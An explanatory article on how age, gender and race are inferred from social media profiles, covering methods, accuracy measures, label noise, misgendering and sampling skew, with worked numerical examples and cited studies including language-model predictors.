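# Bias and Fairness in Predicting Protected Demographic Attributes from Social Media Data

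## How demographic attributes are predicted from social media data

Demographic prediction, or demographic inference, is the estimation of a person's age, gender, race or ethnicity from other information about them. Social media platforms hold plenty of such information, including names, posts, photographs and lists of contacts, but outsiders rarely see the attributes themselves. Twitter, which supplied most of the data for this research before it became X in 2023, did not ask its users for their gender. A *demographic predictor* is a model that estimates the missing attribute. Age, gender, race and ethnicity are *protected attributes*, meaning that the law or ethics restricts treating people differently because of them, so a predictor that works well for some groups and badly for others raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy.

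Public health researchers have been among the main users of these predictions. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) cites a 2021 review that counted 755 studies using digital data for public health surveillance. Like opinion researchers, a team that tracks attitudes to vaccines through posts needs demographic data to compare groups and to correct for the platform's unrepresentative membership. In a 2024 review, *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age*, O'Connor, Golder and colleagues note that Twitter over-represented Americans under 30 and under-represented those over 65. With a predicted age for each user, the team can give older users' posts more weight.

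Platforms predict demographic attributes partly to help advertisers reach particular groups. Twitter announced in *Gender targeting for promoted products* (2012) that it would infer users' gender from a variety of signals. Adweek's *Twitter Launches Gender Targeting For Promoted Products* reports that these included profile names and the accounts a user follows. Google's *About demographic targeting* describes age, gender and parental-status categories for advertisers, with an "Unknown" category for people whose details the company has not identified. Platforms also estimate age to restrict what minors can do. Researchers who test other AI systems for bias use predicted attributes when they lack true ones, as in *Polarization by Default* (2026). *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017) notes that the data behind commercial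 predictions are usually closed to academics, so most published accuracy figures describe academic predictors that use public profiles.

### From accounts to predictions

Researchers start by collecting accounts. They have usually done this through a platform's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data, selecting accounts at random or by keyword, language or place. Careful teams remove accounts that belong to companies or bots.

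Some of the remaining accounts then need labels. A *self-reported label* is what the person states about themselves, for example in a survey that also asks for their Twitter handle or in a post such as "turning 27 today". A *perceived label* is another person's judgement of the attribute, based on a name, text or picture. O'Connor and colleagues found 24 studies that built their own labelled data for gender. In 11 of them, annotators judged gender by looking at the profiles. Another 11 used automatic or semi-automatic rules, such as searching for the words "mother" or "uncle".

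Next the researchers turn each account into inputs. For most models these are numbers, such as how often the user writes a certain word, whether the first name ends in a vowel, and how many accounts the user follows. The researchers then fit a model to the labelled examples. Logistic regression, a common choice in the Twitter literature, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

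Researchers must then choose a probability threshold for assigning a label. A user with a 55% probability of being a woman is labeled a woman at a 50% threshold but gets no prediction at a 90% threshold. Withholding a prediction, called *abstention*, reduces mistakes but can leave most users without one. *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users* (Golder, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) cites one study in which Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, reached 99% confidence about race for only 9% of users.

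Finally, the researchers apply the predictor to users without labels, who are the *target population*. The *reference population* is the people whose known attributes they used to build the predictor. Some methods skip the training and look up a first name in birth records or a surname in a census table. For these methods, the reference population is everyone in the records or the census.

### The inputs

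Names are the oldest input and the easiest to use. A first name suggests gender and, less reliably, decade of birth, while a surname suggests ethnic origin. Not all users give a first name. Cesare and colleagues cite a study in which 64% of Twitter users did, and about 72% of those were male.

The vocabulary, slang, dialect, emoji and topics in people's posts vary with age and background. Profile descriptions are shorter but often more direct, since people mention grandchildren, pronouns, a college or a nationality. *A Comparative Study of Demographic Attribute Inference in Twitter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2015 conference volume, published online 2021) compared several inputs and found that profile descriptions were the strongest signal for ethnicity and age.

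A face-analysis program or a human judge can estimate all three attributes from a user's photograph. However, many users post a picture of a pet, a landscape or a celebrity instead of themselves. O'Connor and colleagues cite a comparison in which only about 30% of Twitter users had a single detectable face in their picture.

People tend to connect with others like themselves, so researchers can predict a user's attributes from the accounts they follow or from what their friends and followers write. Researchers also use behavioural data, such as where a user posts from and how they set up their profile. Some have matched the coordinates attached to tweets with census data on the surrounding blocks, which describes the neighbourhood and only indirectly the person. One team in the review by Cesare and colleagues predicted gender with 71% accuracy from five profile colours.

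### What the Twitter studies reported

Two scoping reviews, which map research in a field without pooling its results, show how large the Twitter literature grew. Golder and colleagues screened 1,249 records on race and ethnicity, up to May 2021, and included 67 studies. O'Connor and colleagues screened 684 records on gender and age, from 2017 onwards, and included 74 studies. Of these 74, 42 predicted only gender, 8 predicted only age, and 24 predicted both.

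The systems in both reviews predate 2025, so their results are historical. Reported accuracy, the share of users classified correctly, ranged from 51% to 97% for gender, 43% to 86% for age, and 45% to 93% for race or ethnicity.

The reported performance ranges are hard to interpret. Studies divided age into between two and ten groups, and telling teenagers from adults is far easier than choosing among five age bands. Of the 44 studies that developed their own gender predictors, 41 used only the categories "male" and "female". Almost every team used a different test set, and when one team tried its models on a second dataset, all but two of the models performed worse. A third of the studies on predicting race and ethnicity did not measure performance. Where researchers measured accuracy separately for each group, it was significantly lower for people of colour. One name-based method in the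 review by Golder and colleagues correctly classified 94% of White users and 33% of Black users.

Golder and colleagues note that Twitter's terms prohibited inferring an individual user's racial or ethnic origin and allowed academics to do only aggregate analysis. They suggest that the company was mainly concerned with commercial uses.

### The loss of cheap data and the move to language models

Most of this work depended on free access to platform data. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) dates a "golden age" of such data from about 2010. Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Researchers who had collected millions of tweets a day for free now had to pay $100 a month for 10,000, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023). A survey of 167 researchers found more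 than 100 projects cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. An open letter in Nieman Lab put the price of large-scale access at $42,000 to $210,000 a month.

Other platforms have not made up for this loss. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that the research interfaces of TikTok and Instagram return only a delayed and filtered subset of what users see. Access to X's data may improve. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in July that the company would give eligible researchers free access to public data and had six months to carry out the plan. In the meantime, the old labelled collections are hard to replace, and they shrink as users delete their posts.

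Researchers also use general language models instead of purpose-built predictors. They give the model a profile and ask it for the user's demographic attributes, which requires no demographic training set. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 263 American profiles from X, adding one kind of input at a time. They used the older GPT-4o for the last step, which added photographs. The table gives the share of profiles for which the model's answer matched the label.

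| Input | Age (six groups) | Gender | Race or ethnicity (five groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 35% | 94% | 69% |
| Plus profile description | 44% | 94% | 72% |
| Plus one post | 51% | 95% | 77% |
| Plus two more posts | 52% | 97% | 80% |
| Plus profile photograph | 58% | 98% | 85% |

Names alone were nearly enough to predict gender in this sample, while age was hard to predict even with all the available data. The approach predicted all three attributes correctly for only 49% of users. It still outperformed M3, a 2019 predictor that combines text and images, scoring 66% against M3's 51% on three broad age groups.

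These figures probably overstate the models' performance. Annotators assigned the gender and race labels from pronouns, names, selfies and posts, much the same evidence the models received, and Yang and colleagues excluded users whose cues were ambiguous.

Some language models can now retrieve social media profiles by browsing the web. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), the tested models guessed demographics even for suspended accounts, and their accuracy for gender and political orientation did not differ significantly between suspended and other accounts. This suggests that the models relied heavily on the account name.

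### Measuring a predictor

A predictor can have high overall accuracy and still misclassify almost everyone in a smaller group. The next table shows invented results for a predictor that classified 1,000 users, 800 in group A and 200 in group B.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in A | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Truly in B | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

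The *base rate* of a group is its share of the population, here 80% for A and 20% for B. The predictor classifies 760 + 60 = 820 of the 1,000 users correctly, an accuracy of 82%. This should be compared with the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always predicting the largest group. Predicting A for everyone is 80% accurate but identifies no one in B.

*Recall* is the share of a group's true members whom the model places in that group. It is 95% (760/800) for A and 30% (60/200) for B. *Precision* is the share of people placed in a group who truly belong to it. It is 84% (760/900) for A and 60% (60/100) for B.

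Changing the threshold trades precision against recall. Suppose the analyst lowers the threshold for B, so that the predictor assigns 180 users to B, 90 of them correctly. Recall for B rises from 30% to 45%, and precision falls from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy drops to 80%, so an analyst who looked only at accuracy would reject a setting that finds 50% more members of B.

Precision also depends on the base rate. If the original predictor classifies another 1,000 users, only 100 of whom belong to B, with the same error rates within each group, it correctly identifies 30 members of B and wrongly labels 45 members of A as B. Precision for B falls to 40%, although the model has not changed.

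A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, among people given a 70% probability of having an attribute, about 70% have it. Calibration is useful for estimating a group's total size, but it does not guarantee that the predictor can identify the group's members. A model that gave every user in the invented table a 20% probability of belonging to B would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell the groups apart.

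In practice, a predictor can come very close to assigning everyone to the majority group. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, asked language models to infer the attributes of 1,000 survey respondents from the text of their Twitter posts. The respondents had reported their own race, and 79% were White. Anthropic's Claude was right about race 79% of the time, the same accuracy as labelling everyone White. Its recall was 96% for White respondents, 22% for Hispanic respondents, 17% for Black respondents and 0% to 3% for other groups. GPT-4o mini and Gemini abstained on 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute, so in most cases they gave too few answers to evaluate.

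In the sample that Yang and colleagues used, 89 of 263 users were White, so always guessing the largest group would be right 34% of the time. GPT-5's 69% accuracy from names alone is well above that baseline, though below Claude's 79%.

### Three sources of unequal error

A recall of 30% for group B could have several causes, and each calls for a different repair.

The labels in a dataset may not match the attribute they are meant to record, a problem called *label noise*. If annotators working from photographs mistook many members of B for members of A, a model trained on their labels will reproduce the mistake. The same labels are usually used for testing, so the measured recall is unreliable too. Only a check against self-reports, not better training, will reveal the problem.

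Some people may be missing from the data. *Sampling skew* is a difference in make-up between the people in the data and the people the model is applied to. A predictor trained on only a few dozen members of group B, or only on young ones, has had little chance to learn how the rest of the group writes or what its members call themselves. More data from the missing people should help in this case.

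Signals may be less informative about some people than others, in which case more data of the same kind will not help. Suppose 60 members of group A and 40 members of group B share a surname. Even with perfect labels and a complete sample, the most accurate guess from the surname alone is A for everyone, which misclassifies all 40 members of B. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5, when given only names, often confused Asian and Hispanic users with other groups. They suggest that this may be because many people from those backgrounds use anglicised or culturally neutral names online. A more informative input might distinguish these users, if they provide one.

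When researchers discard every profile that annotators find ambiguous, they remove the people with the weakest demographic signals from both the training data and the test data. The reported accuracy then applies only to people who were easy to classify.

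## Errors in the labels used for training and testing

When a label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error, and an incorrect one can count as correct. How often labels are wrong depends on their source and on the people they describe.

### How researchers obtain labels

Asking people directly is the most reliable way to label their demographics. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, treat survey answers as the gold standard for race, but note that the expense of surveys keeps these datasets small or skewed. The survey they used for testing covered 3,572 Twitter users, 81% of them White and less than 4% (roughly 130 people) Asian. Survey answers can also be wrong when respondents joke or when none of the options fits them.

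Statements in profiles, such as "mother of two", are easy to collect, but they may be out of date, ironic or about someone else. Most users don't make such statements. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) could find an age in only 0.2% of the Twitter profiles they collected.

Platforms usually ask for a date of birth at sign-up. Children who are too young for the service have a reason to enter an earlier year, so false dates are likely to be most common among the users an age limit is meant to protect. Meta has also taken age labels from birthday posts.

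A name list gives each user the gender or ethnic group most common among people with that name. It works badly for unisex names and for people whose names come from a country the list does not cover. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nicola and Andrea, which parents tend to give to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany. These mistakes do not average out in a large sample. If 60% of the people with a certain name are women and the researcher labels everyone with that name as a woman, the other 40% get the wrong label.

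Researchers can label accounts by paying strangers to look at them and guess the user's demographic attribute. This works even for users who state nothing about themselves, but it assumes that strangers can tell the attribute from the account.

Survey answers, profile statements and birth dates are self-reported labels, which record how people identify. A health researcher needs these to compare men's and women's attitudes, or to weight a sample against a census in which people also described themselves. Strangers' guesses are perceived labels, which record how others would classify a person from the evidence they see. Labels from name lists involve no human judge, but they resemble perceived labels because they are inferred from a person's name rather than reported by that person.

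Researchers often confuse people's identities with annotators' judgements of them. Gautam and colleagues found this problem in several evaluations of name-based gender predictors, which set out to measure people's own gender but sometimes treated annotators' judgements as the truth. They argue that nobody can know how often a predictor gets people's identities wrong without asking those people, and that answers from one population may be useless for another. One of the larger checks used self-reports from nearly 20,000 people who had written English-language social science articles, mostly in the United States, so its error rates would be of little use to a researcher studying users in India.

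### How accurately strangers guess

Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, used an online game in which players read 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch Twitter user, with names replaced and links removed, and guessed the user's gender and age. Over three months in 2013, the team collected 41,989 usable guesses about 200 users, or about 210 per user.

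For 84% of the users, most players guessed the gender correctly. The majority was wrong about the other 32 users, 16 women and 16 men. Individual players who made at least seven guesses were right 71% of the time on average, so pooling the guesses made them much more accurate, but it could not help when most players shared the same mistaken expectation. For example, 77% of 181 players thought a 16-year-old boy was a girl. He used heart symbols in his tweets and wrote mostly to female friends. A model trained on the words of other Twitter users also misclassified 21 of the 32 users, which suggests that gender was hard for anyone to infer from their tweets.

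Players' average guess about a user's age was off by 4.8 years. They tended to overestimate the ages of the youngest users and underestimate those of users in their late twenties and older, with the underestimates growing with age. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because people between about 30 and 55 face the most pressure at work to use standard language, which leaves fewer differences in language between older age groups. However, only 32 of the 200 users were 40 or older.

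The experiment's own labels were also a weakness, because the "true" gender and age came from annotators who did not know the users and had judged them from their tweets, Twitter profiles and pages on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. The game therefore tested how well players' guesses from tweets alone matched the judgments of annotators who had seen much more.

*Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) used self-reported labels instead. The 2,607 users in the gender task had stated their gender on public profiles linked to their Twitter accounts, and the 826 users in the age task had given their year of birth in an online survey. Nine annotators in the United States, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each user's gender or age from 20 tweets.

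Individual guesses about gender were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority of nine guesses was right for 85.8% of users. Recall was 88.3% for women and 83.5% for men, a gap that did not appear in the smaller Dutch experiment. Accuracy hardly improved beyond five guesses per user, so hiring more annotators would not have removed the remaining errors.

Many of these errors came from annotators relying too heavily on stereotypes that were partly accurate. Men in the sample did write more about sports, politics, business and technology, but annotators treated these topics as stronger evidence of a male author than they were. They also gave too much weight to feelings, shopping, housework and beauty as signs of a female author. As a result, men who often wrote about their feelings were especially likely to be mislabeled.

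Flekova and colleagues also trained a word-count model on other users' self-reports. Unlike the annotators, the model had higher recall for men (85.4%) than for women (80.4%), so weak signals in the tweets cannot fully explain why the annotators did worse on men. Combining the annotators' guesses with the model's raised accuracy to 87.7%, higher than either alone.

Annotators found age harder to guess. A single guess was off by 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.6 years for giving everyone the average age of the sample. Averaging nine guesses reduced the error to about 6 years. Again, the error rose steeply with age, and annotators guessed too low for older users. This happened in both the Dutch and American experiments, so a dataset of ages perceived from text probably records many older people as younger than they are, and a model trained on it will learn to make the same error.

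### What agreement between annotators measures

Most projects that use annotators have no self-reports to check them against. They report how often the annotators agree with each other, usually with a statistic called *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the gender task run by Flekova and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 70% of the time. They labelled about half the users as women, so random guesses in the same proportions would have agreed about 50% of the time. Kappa was therefore about (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Fleiss' kappa is the version for more than two annotators.

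Kappa's correction for chance agreement is larger when one group dominates. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of a set of photographs as White and the rest as Black. They would agree on 82% of the photographs by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

Chakraborty and colleagues used the face-analysis service Face++ to estimate the gender, race and age group of about 1.7 million American Twitter users. To check the service, they asked three volunteers to label 100 randomly chosen profile pictures and compared its answers with the majority label for each picture.

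| Attribute | Agreement among volunteers (Fleiss' kappa) | Face++ answers matching the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.0 | 88% |
| Race | 0.865 | 79% |
| Age group | 0.58 | 68% |

The age groups were 13–19, 20–39, 40–64, and 65 and over. The volunteers had particular trouble with people whose ages were near a boundary. When Chakraborty and colleagues allowed for the service's error range and accepted either neighbouring group for these people, the match for age rose to 83%.

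A kappa of 1.0 for gender means that three people inferred the same gender from each picture, but the people pictured might disagree. In *SynPAIN* (2025), a dataset of computer-generated faces showing pain, two annotators agreed perfectly on gender and age, although the faces belong to no real people and have no true gender or age. The annotators were recognising shared conventions about what men, women and older people look like.

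The 88% for Face++ therefore measures how well the service reproduces human perception. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) describes a study that compared the service's gender labels with words people used about themselves in their Twitter profiles, such as "wife" or "dad". The labels matched those words for 82% of 2,433 women and 86% of 2,033 men. Both scores are lower than 88%, but the studies used different samples, so the type of label may not explain the whole difference.

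Low agreement can reflect genuine ambiguity as well as careless work. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence of this from language tasks, where disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. A majority vote discards any record of that disagreement. In the Dutch game, 46% of players judged a 40-year-old woman to be female, so the majority label recorded her as a man. A 15-year-old girl whom 96% of players recognised as female got a label that looked equally certain. Researchers can distinguish the two cases if they store the share of votes.

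### Noise that differs by group

Label noise does the most damage to fairness when labellers misjudge some groups more often than others. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), a paper on correcting noisy labels, distinguishes noise that depends on a person's true class from noise that also depends on a protected attribute. In demographic prediction the class is usually a protected attribute itself, so labellers who mislabel one class more often than another create group-dependent noise. A second attribute can add to the problem. Players of the Dutch game disagreed more about the gender of older women than of younger women.

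Label errors can make test results misleading. In a hypothetical population of 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, labellers record 30% of B as A and 2% of A as B.

| | Recorded as A | Recorded as B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in A | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Truly in B | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 912 | 88 | 1,000 |

Suppose a researcher tests a model that classifies all 1,000 people correctly, but treats the recorded labels as the truth. Of the 88 people recorded as B, the model places 70 in B, so its measured recall for B is 79.5%. Of the 912 recorded as A, it places 882 in A, a measured recall of 96.7%, so the model seems biased against B even though it makes no errors.

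Suppose another model copies the labellers exactly, mistakes included. It scores 100% for both groups on their labels, but it finds only 70% of the people who truly belong to B, compared with 98% of those who belong to A. A researcher who compared the two models on these labels would choose the one that copies the labellers and report that it treats both groups equally.

Labelling errors distort measured accuracy when one group is small, even if they occur at the same rate in both groups. In an invented population of 900 members of A and 100 of B, labellers who mislabelled 5% of each group would record 45 members of A as B and 5 members of B as A. Of the 140 people recorded as B, almost a third would belong to A. A model that identified everyone's true group would therefore score 68% on people recorded as B and 99% on those recorded as A.

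Flekova and colleagues measured how training on perceived labels affects a classifier. They trained the same type of classifier twice on the same 2,607 users, once with the annotators' majority labels and once with self-reports, and tested both versions against the self-reported gender of other users. The version trained on perceived labels correctly identified 79% of the men and 87% of the women, compared with 86% and 85% for the version trained on self-reports. Overall accuracy was only two points lower with perceived labels (83.4% against 85.3%), which obscured the loss of about seven points for men.

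Other kinds of annotation show similar gaps. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) examined 1,001 short descriptions of events whose writers had stated their gender and the emotion they felt. Annotators' emotion labels were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's texts and 23.6% of the time for women's. This gap is smaller than in the invented case and concerns emotions, but classifiers trained on such labels could inherit it.

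A model's test scores can be too high when another model produced the test labels. *False Confidence* (2026) documented this problem in medical software that outlines structures in neck scans. The dataset combined outlines drawn by experts with outlines produced by a model trained on the experts' work. New models trained on the same expert outlines produced results closer to the machine-made outlines than to the experts' own. Testing against the machine-made outlines overstated performance by about 8 points on an overlap scale of 0 to 100, and it could reverse the result of a fairness test. Researchers who use one demographic predictor to label the test data for another run a similar risk, especially if both were trained on the same data. *False Confidence* recommends marking which labels came from experts and which from machines.

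*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives a simple example in which training on noisy labels creates a false appearance of fairness.

### Categories that leave people out

A dataset that labels gender only as "male" or "female" has no correct label for non-binary people, so collecting more data in the same way produces more wrong labels. A predictor with only those two outputs has a recall of 0% for non-binary people, but testing will not reveal this because the test labels use the same two categories.

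Keyes examined 58 papers on recognising gender from images, published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories, and 72.4% treated it as unchangeable. Keyes also read 12 studies that used such tools, nearly all of them on behaviour in social networks. None of the 12 mentioned transgender people or any limitation in how the tools defined gender.

People who label gender by appearance may mislabel transgender men and women, even though a correct category exists for them. Keyes quotes a paper in which the researchers listed a photograph their model had labelled female among its errors, writing that "we suspect it is a man in a wig". They had not asked the person. If the person was a woman, the researchers recorded a correct answer as an error.

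*Misgendering* means assigning someone a gender other than their own. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people about software that recognises gender from faces, bodies or voices. Three participants, who described themselves as non-binary, genderqueer and bigender, said that strangers always misgendered them. A dataset labelled with strangers' guesses would presumably mislabel all three.

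Seven of the 13 interview participants thought that being misgendered by software would be worse than being misgendered by a person. Some said that you can correct a person, and others that a computer's classification would seem more objective. Three thought it would be equally bad. The other three thought it would be less bad. Two of them would see a flaw in the technology and judge its designers, and one felt that a machine's mistake is less intentional. The interviews show what the harm can consist of, but with so few participants they cannot show how common each view is.

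One technologist told Hamidi and colleagues that adding more gender categories would not solve the problem, because appearance does not reveal gender. Later work on photographs partly supports this. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels the people in a large collection of web images, concludes that visual cues are generally inadequate even for judging who *looks* non-binary. It cites another image dataset, FACET, in which annotators chose "nonbinary" for less than 1% of their gender labels. That percentage alone is not enough to determine how many non-binary people the annotators missed, because they did not know how the people pictured identified.

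Extra categories help when people label themselves, because a survey with more answers or a blank space lets a non-binary respondent answer correctly. But a predictor still needs enough examples and some signal in the data to learn from.

Racial categories create similar problems. Wood-Doughty and colleagues treated four groups (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic) as mutually exclusive and left out people who described themselves as Native American or as belonging to two or more races. They put the multiracial share of Americans at 2%, a figure from around the 2000 census; the 2020 census, which asked and coded the question differently, counted about 10%. American surveys also often ask about Hispanic origin separately from race, but the dataset allows only one label for a person who is both Black and Hispanic.

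Face++ classified users only as White, Black or Asian. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledged that it did not report Hispanic ethnicity, so the Hispanic users among their 1.7 million appeared only under one of the three racial labels. Researchers have a practical reason to use few categories because small groups are hard to test reliably. Wood-Doughty and colleagues said they lacked the data to validate finer categories.

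### When perceived labels are the right measure

Perceived race can be a better label than self-reported race when a study is about how other people treat a user. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Twitter users reply more rudely to Black people. Those replying usually do not know how the person they are replying to identifies, so they react to a name, a picture and a way of writing. Someone who identifies as Black but whom most strangers take for White may not receive the same replies as someone they take for Black. Self-reported race could therefore hide part of the discrimination.

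Gautam and colleagues, who otherwise criticize guessing people's attributes, accept annotators' labels for studies of how others perceive someone. Flekova and colleagues similarly consider perceived labels more suitable for some software that interacts with people.

This defence works only if the annotators see what the people in the study saw. Guesses from 20 tweets without a photograph are weak evidence of how readers reacted to an account with one. The annotators should also share the readers' expectations, since an Italian and a German may infer opposite genders from the name Andrea. A single study may need labels for both identity and perception, which can differ for the same person. Gautam and colleagues discuss an analysis of computational linguistics papers that used authors' names to measure who writes the papers, which is a question about identity, and who gets cited, which may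 depend on perception.

Self-reports can still help check perceived labels. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer science faculty, combined name-based and perceived labels and tuned the combination to match survey self-reports as closely as possible. Even so, the researchers interpreted the results as social signals of race and gender across the whole population, and cautioned against reading them as the identities of individual professors.

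## Who is missing from the training data

Even with perfect labels, a predictor can fail if the people it learned from differ from the people it later classifies. People go missing from the training data at several stages. Some never join the platform, and others join but do not post. Among those who post, many either do not reveal the attribute or write in a language the researchers did not search. Others delete their accounts before researchers can study them. Each stage removes more of some groups than of others, which produces sampling skew.

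### Where people drop out

Age affects platform use more consistently than gender or race does. The table shows the share of American adults who said they ever used each of four platforms. The figures come from a survey of 5,511 people that Pew Research Center ran between January and June 2026.

| Group | YouTube | TikTok | Snapchat | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 95% | 65% | 56% | 31% |
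| Ages 30–49 | 91% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Ages 50–64 | 85% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Ages 65 and over | 65% | 11% | 4% | 7% |
| Men | 85% | 31% | 21% | 23% |
| Women | 83% | 43% | 30% | 14% |
| White | 83% | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 85% | 53% | 30% | 20% |
| Black | 84% | 51% | 32% | 25% |
| Asian | 95% | 37% | 23% | 27% |

A sample from X will contain too many men, a sample from TikTok will contain too many women, and both will contain too few older people. White adults are less likely than the other three groups to use either platform, so this first stage does not always leave minorities underrepresented. Surveys like this one also have gaps. In the previous year's edition, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, Gottfried and Park (2025) note that the figures for Asian adults represent only English speakers. In Britain, 11% of male internet users and 7% of female ones reported using no social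 media in 2024, according to Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025).

Researchers usually find accounts through posts, so they miss users who only read. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 49% of adult social media users in Britain post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024, although a change of method makes the trend uncertain. Frequent users are also more likely to appear in a sample of posts. Gottfried and Park found that 15% of American men and 6% of women visited X daily in 2025, a wider relative gap than for using X at all.

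Frequent posters can differ from other users. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses two national election surveys to compare all X users with those who posted about politics. In 2024, users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic, but after weighting by how often people posted, the balance was modestly Republican. Party is not a demographic attribute, but frequent posters could also differ from other users in age or race.

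Some studies set a stricter posting requirement. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), which tests whether software can identify the author of a text, required at least 6,280 words of English comments from each Reddit user, so its sample was mainly long-term users. Other studies use only posts with a location attached. People who share their location are disproportionately urban and coastal, according to *Feeling Left Behind?* (2026), a study of well-being in European regions.

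Most users who post do not state the attribute being predicted, and researchers who need a label have to drop them. For *Less is more?* (2016), Barberá matched Twitter accounts to American voter records by name and county. Only 13.2% of 1.76 million accounts had a unique match. The method excludes people who use a pseudonym or have not registered to vote. It may favour some minorities, because a rare name is more likely to match only one voter. Yang and colleagues excluded users of uncertain age and ended up with few older Asian or Hispanic users.

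The people who remain in the training data tend to share more about themselves. Wood-Doughty, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *How Does Twitter User Behavior Vary Across Demographic Groups?*, ran four gender predictors on a million accounts. All four agreed on only 2% of users. Of these easily classified users, 18.6% had posted a tweet with a location, compared with 7.9% of the whole sample, and 86% had created their accounts before October 2014, compared with half of the sample. A training set of such users would contain little information about newer and more private users.

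Platforms have the same difficulty with users they cannot classify. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) reports that users whose gender is unknown to Google Ads are more likely to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low income, or to be non-binary. Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency whose advertisements for small-business support were reaching too many users labelled male. Google does not let advertisers target unknown users directly, and targeting only the labelled men and women would have excluded them. The researchers therefore divided the budget to use gender targeting while still including unknown users, which reduced the skew at a lower cost than finer targeting.

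Searching for English phrases also misses users who describe themselves in Spanish or Korean, which probably affects recent immigrants most. The word requirement in *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* also selected for non-native speakers with strong English. The model in Barberá's study had a different language problem. It seems to have recognised Hispanic users largely by their Spanish and missed many who tweeted in English.

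Datasets shrink as people delete their accounts or make them private. Researchers could share only the account numbers of Twitter users, so anyone reusing a dataset had to download the profiles again. By 2019, Wood-Doughty and colleagues could no longer retrieve 60% of the users in one older dataset with race labels and 37% in another. Which groups these losses affect most is less clear. A 2017 analysis by Wood-Doughty and colleagues found that about 18% of accounts had disappeared or become private within roughly a year, with almost no difference between groups. But the analysis relied on predicted group labels, and errors in those predictions would blur any real difference.

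The losses multiply. A group's share of people who reach the training set is

share using the platform × share of those who post × share of posters who reveal the attribute × …

At the rates in the table, 310 of every 1,000 Americans under 30 use X, compared with 70 of every 1,000 aged 65 or over. The figures for the later stages are invented for illustration. If 50% of the younger users and 40% of the older ones post, and 20% and 10% of those posters state their age, the data would include 31 younger people and about 3 older ones. The ratio of younger to older people would rise from about four to one on the platform to eleven to one in the data. The three older people would also be unusual for their age, since they post and state how old they are.

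### A dataset of people who state their race

Wood-Doughty and colleagues built one of the largest datasets of Twitter users labelled by race and ethnicity, and their results show how such losses affect a predictor. They took tweets from a 1% sample of Twitter between July 2011 and July 2019 and kept users whose profile description contained one of ten English words, such as "black", "caucasian", "asian" or "latina". They left out statements of national origin, such as "Colombian". This search found 2.67 million users, 2.50 million of whom matched exactly one of four racial or ethnic groups.

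Many of these profiles said nothing about the user's race. To find the ones that did, the team gave each profile a score based on the words near the keyword:

score = sum over nearby words of (1 ÷ distance from the keyword) × (times people used the word to describe themselves ÷ all uses of the word)

Researchers developed a score to distinguish real statements of race from other uses of words such as "Black". They first counted self-descriptions of the form "I'm a …" in 177 million profiles. People often call themselves farmers, so "Black farmer" scores highly. "Black beans farmer" scores lower because "farmer" is further from "Black". The score was 72.4% accurate on a hand-labelled test.

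The team then added four filters to remove profiles that listed other colours, profiles in which a plural noun followed the keyword ("white people"), 286 common phrases such as "black sheep", and keywords inside quotation marks. Together, the filters raised precision, the share of remaining profiles that really stated the user's race, from 76.7% to 86.8%. Filtering out the common phrases helped most, raising precision to 82.5% on its own.

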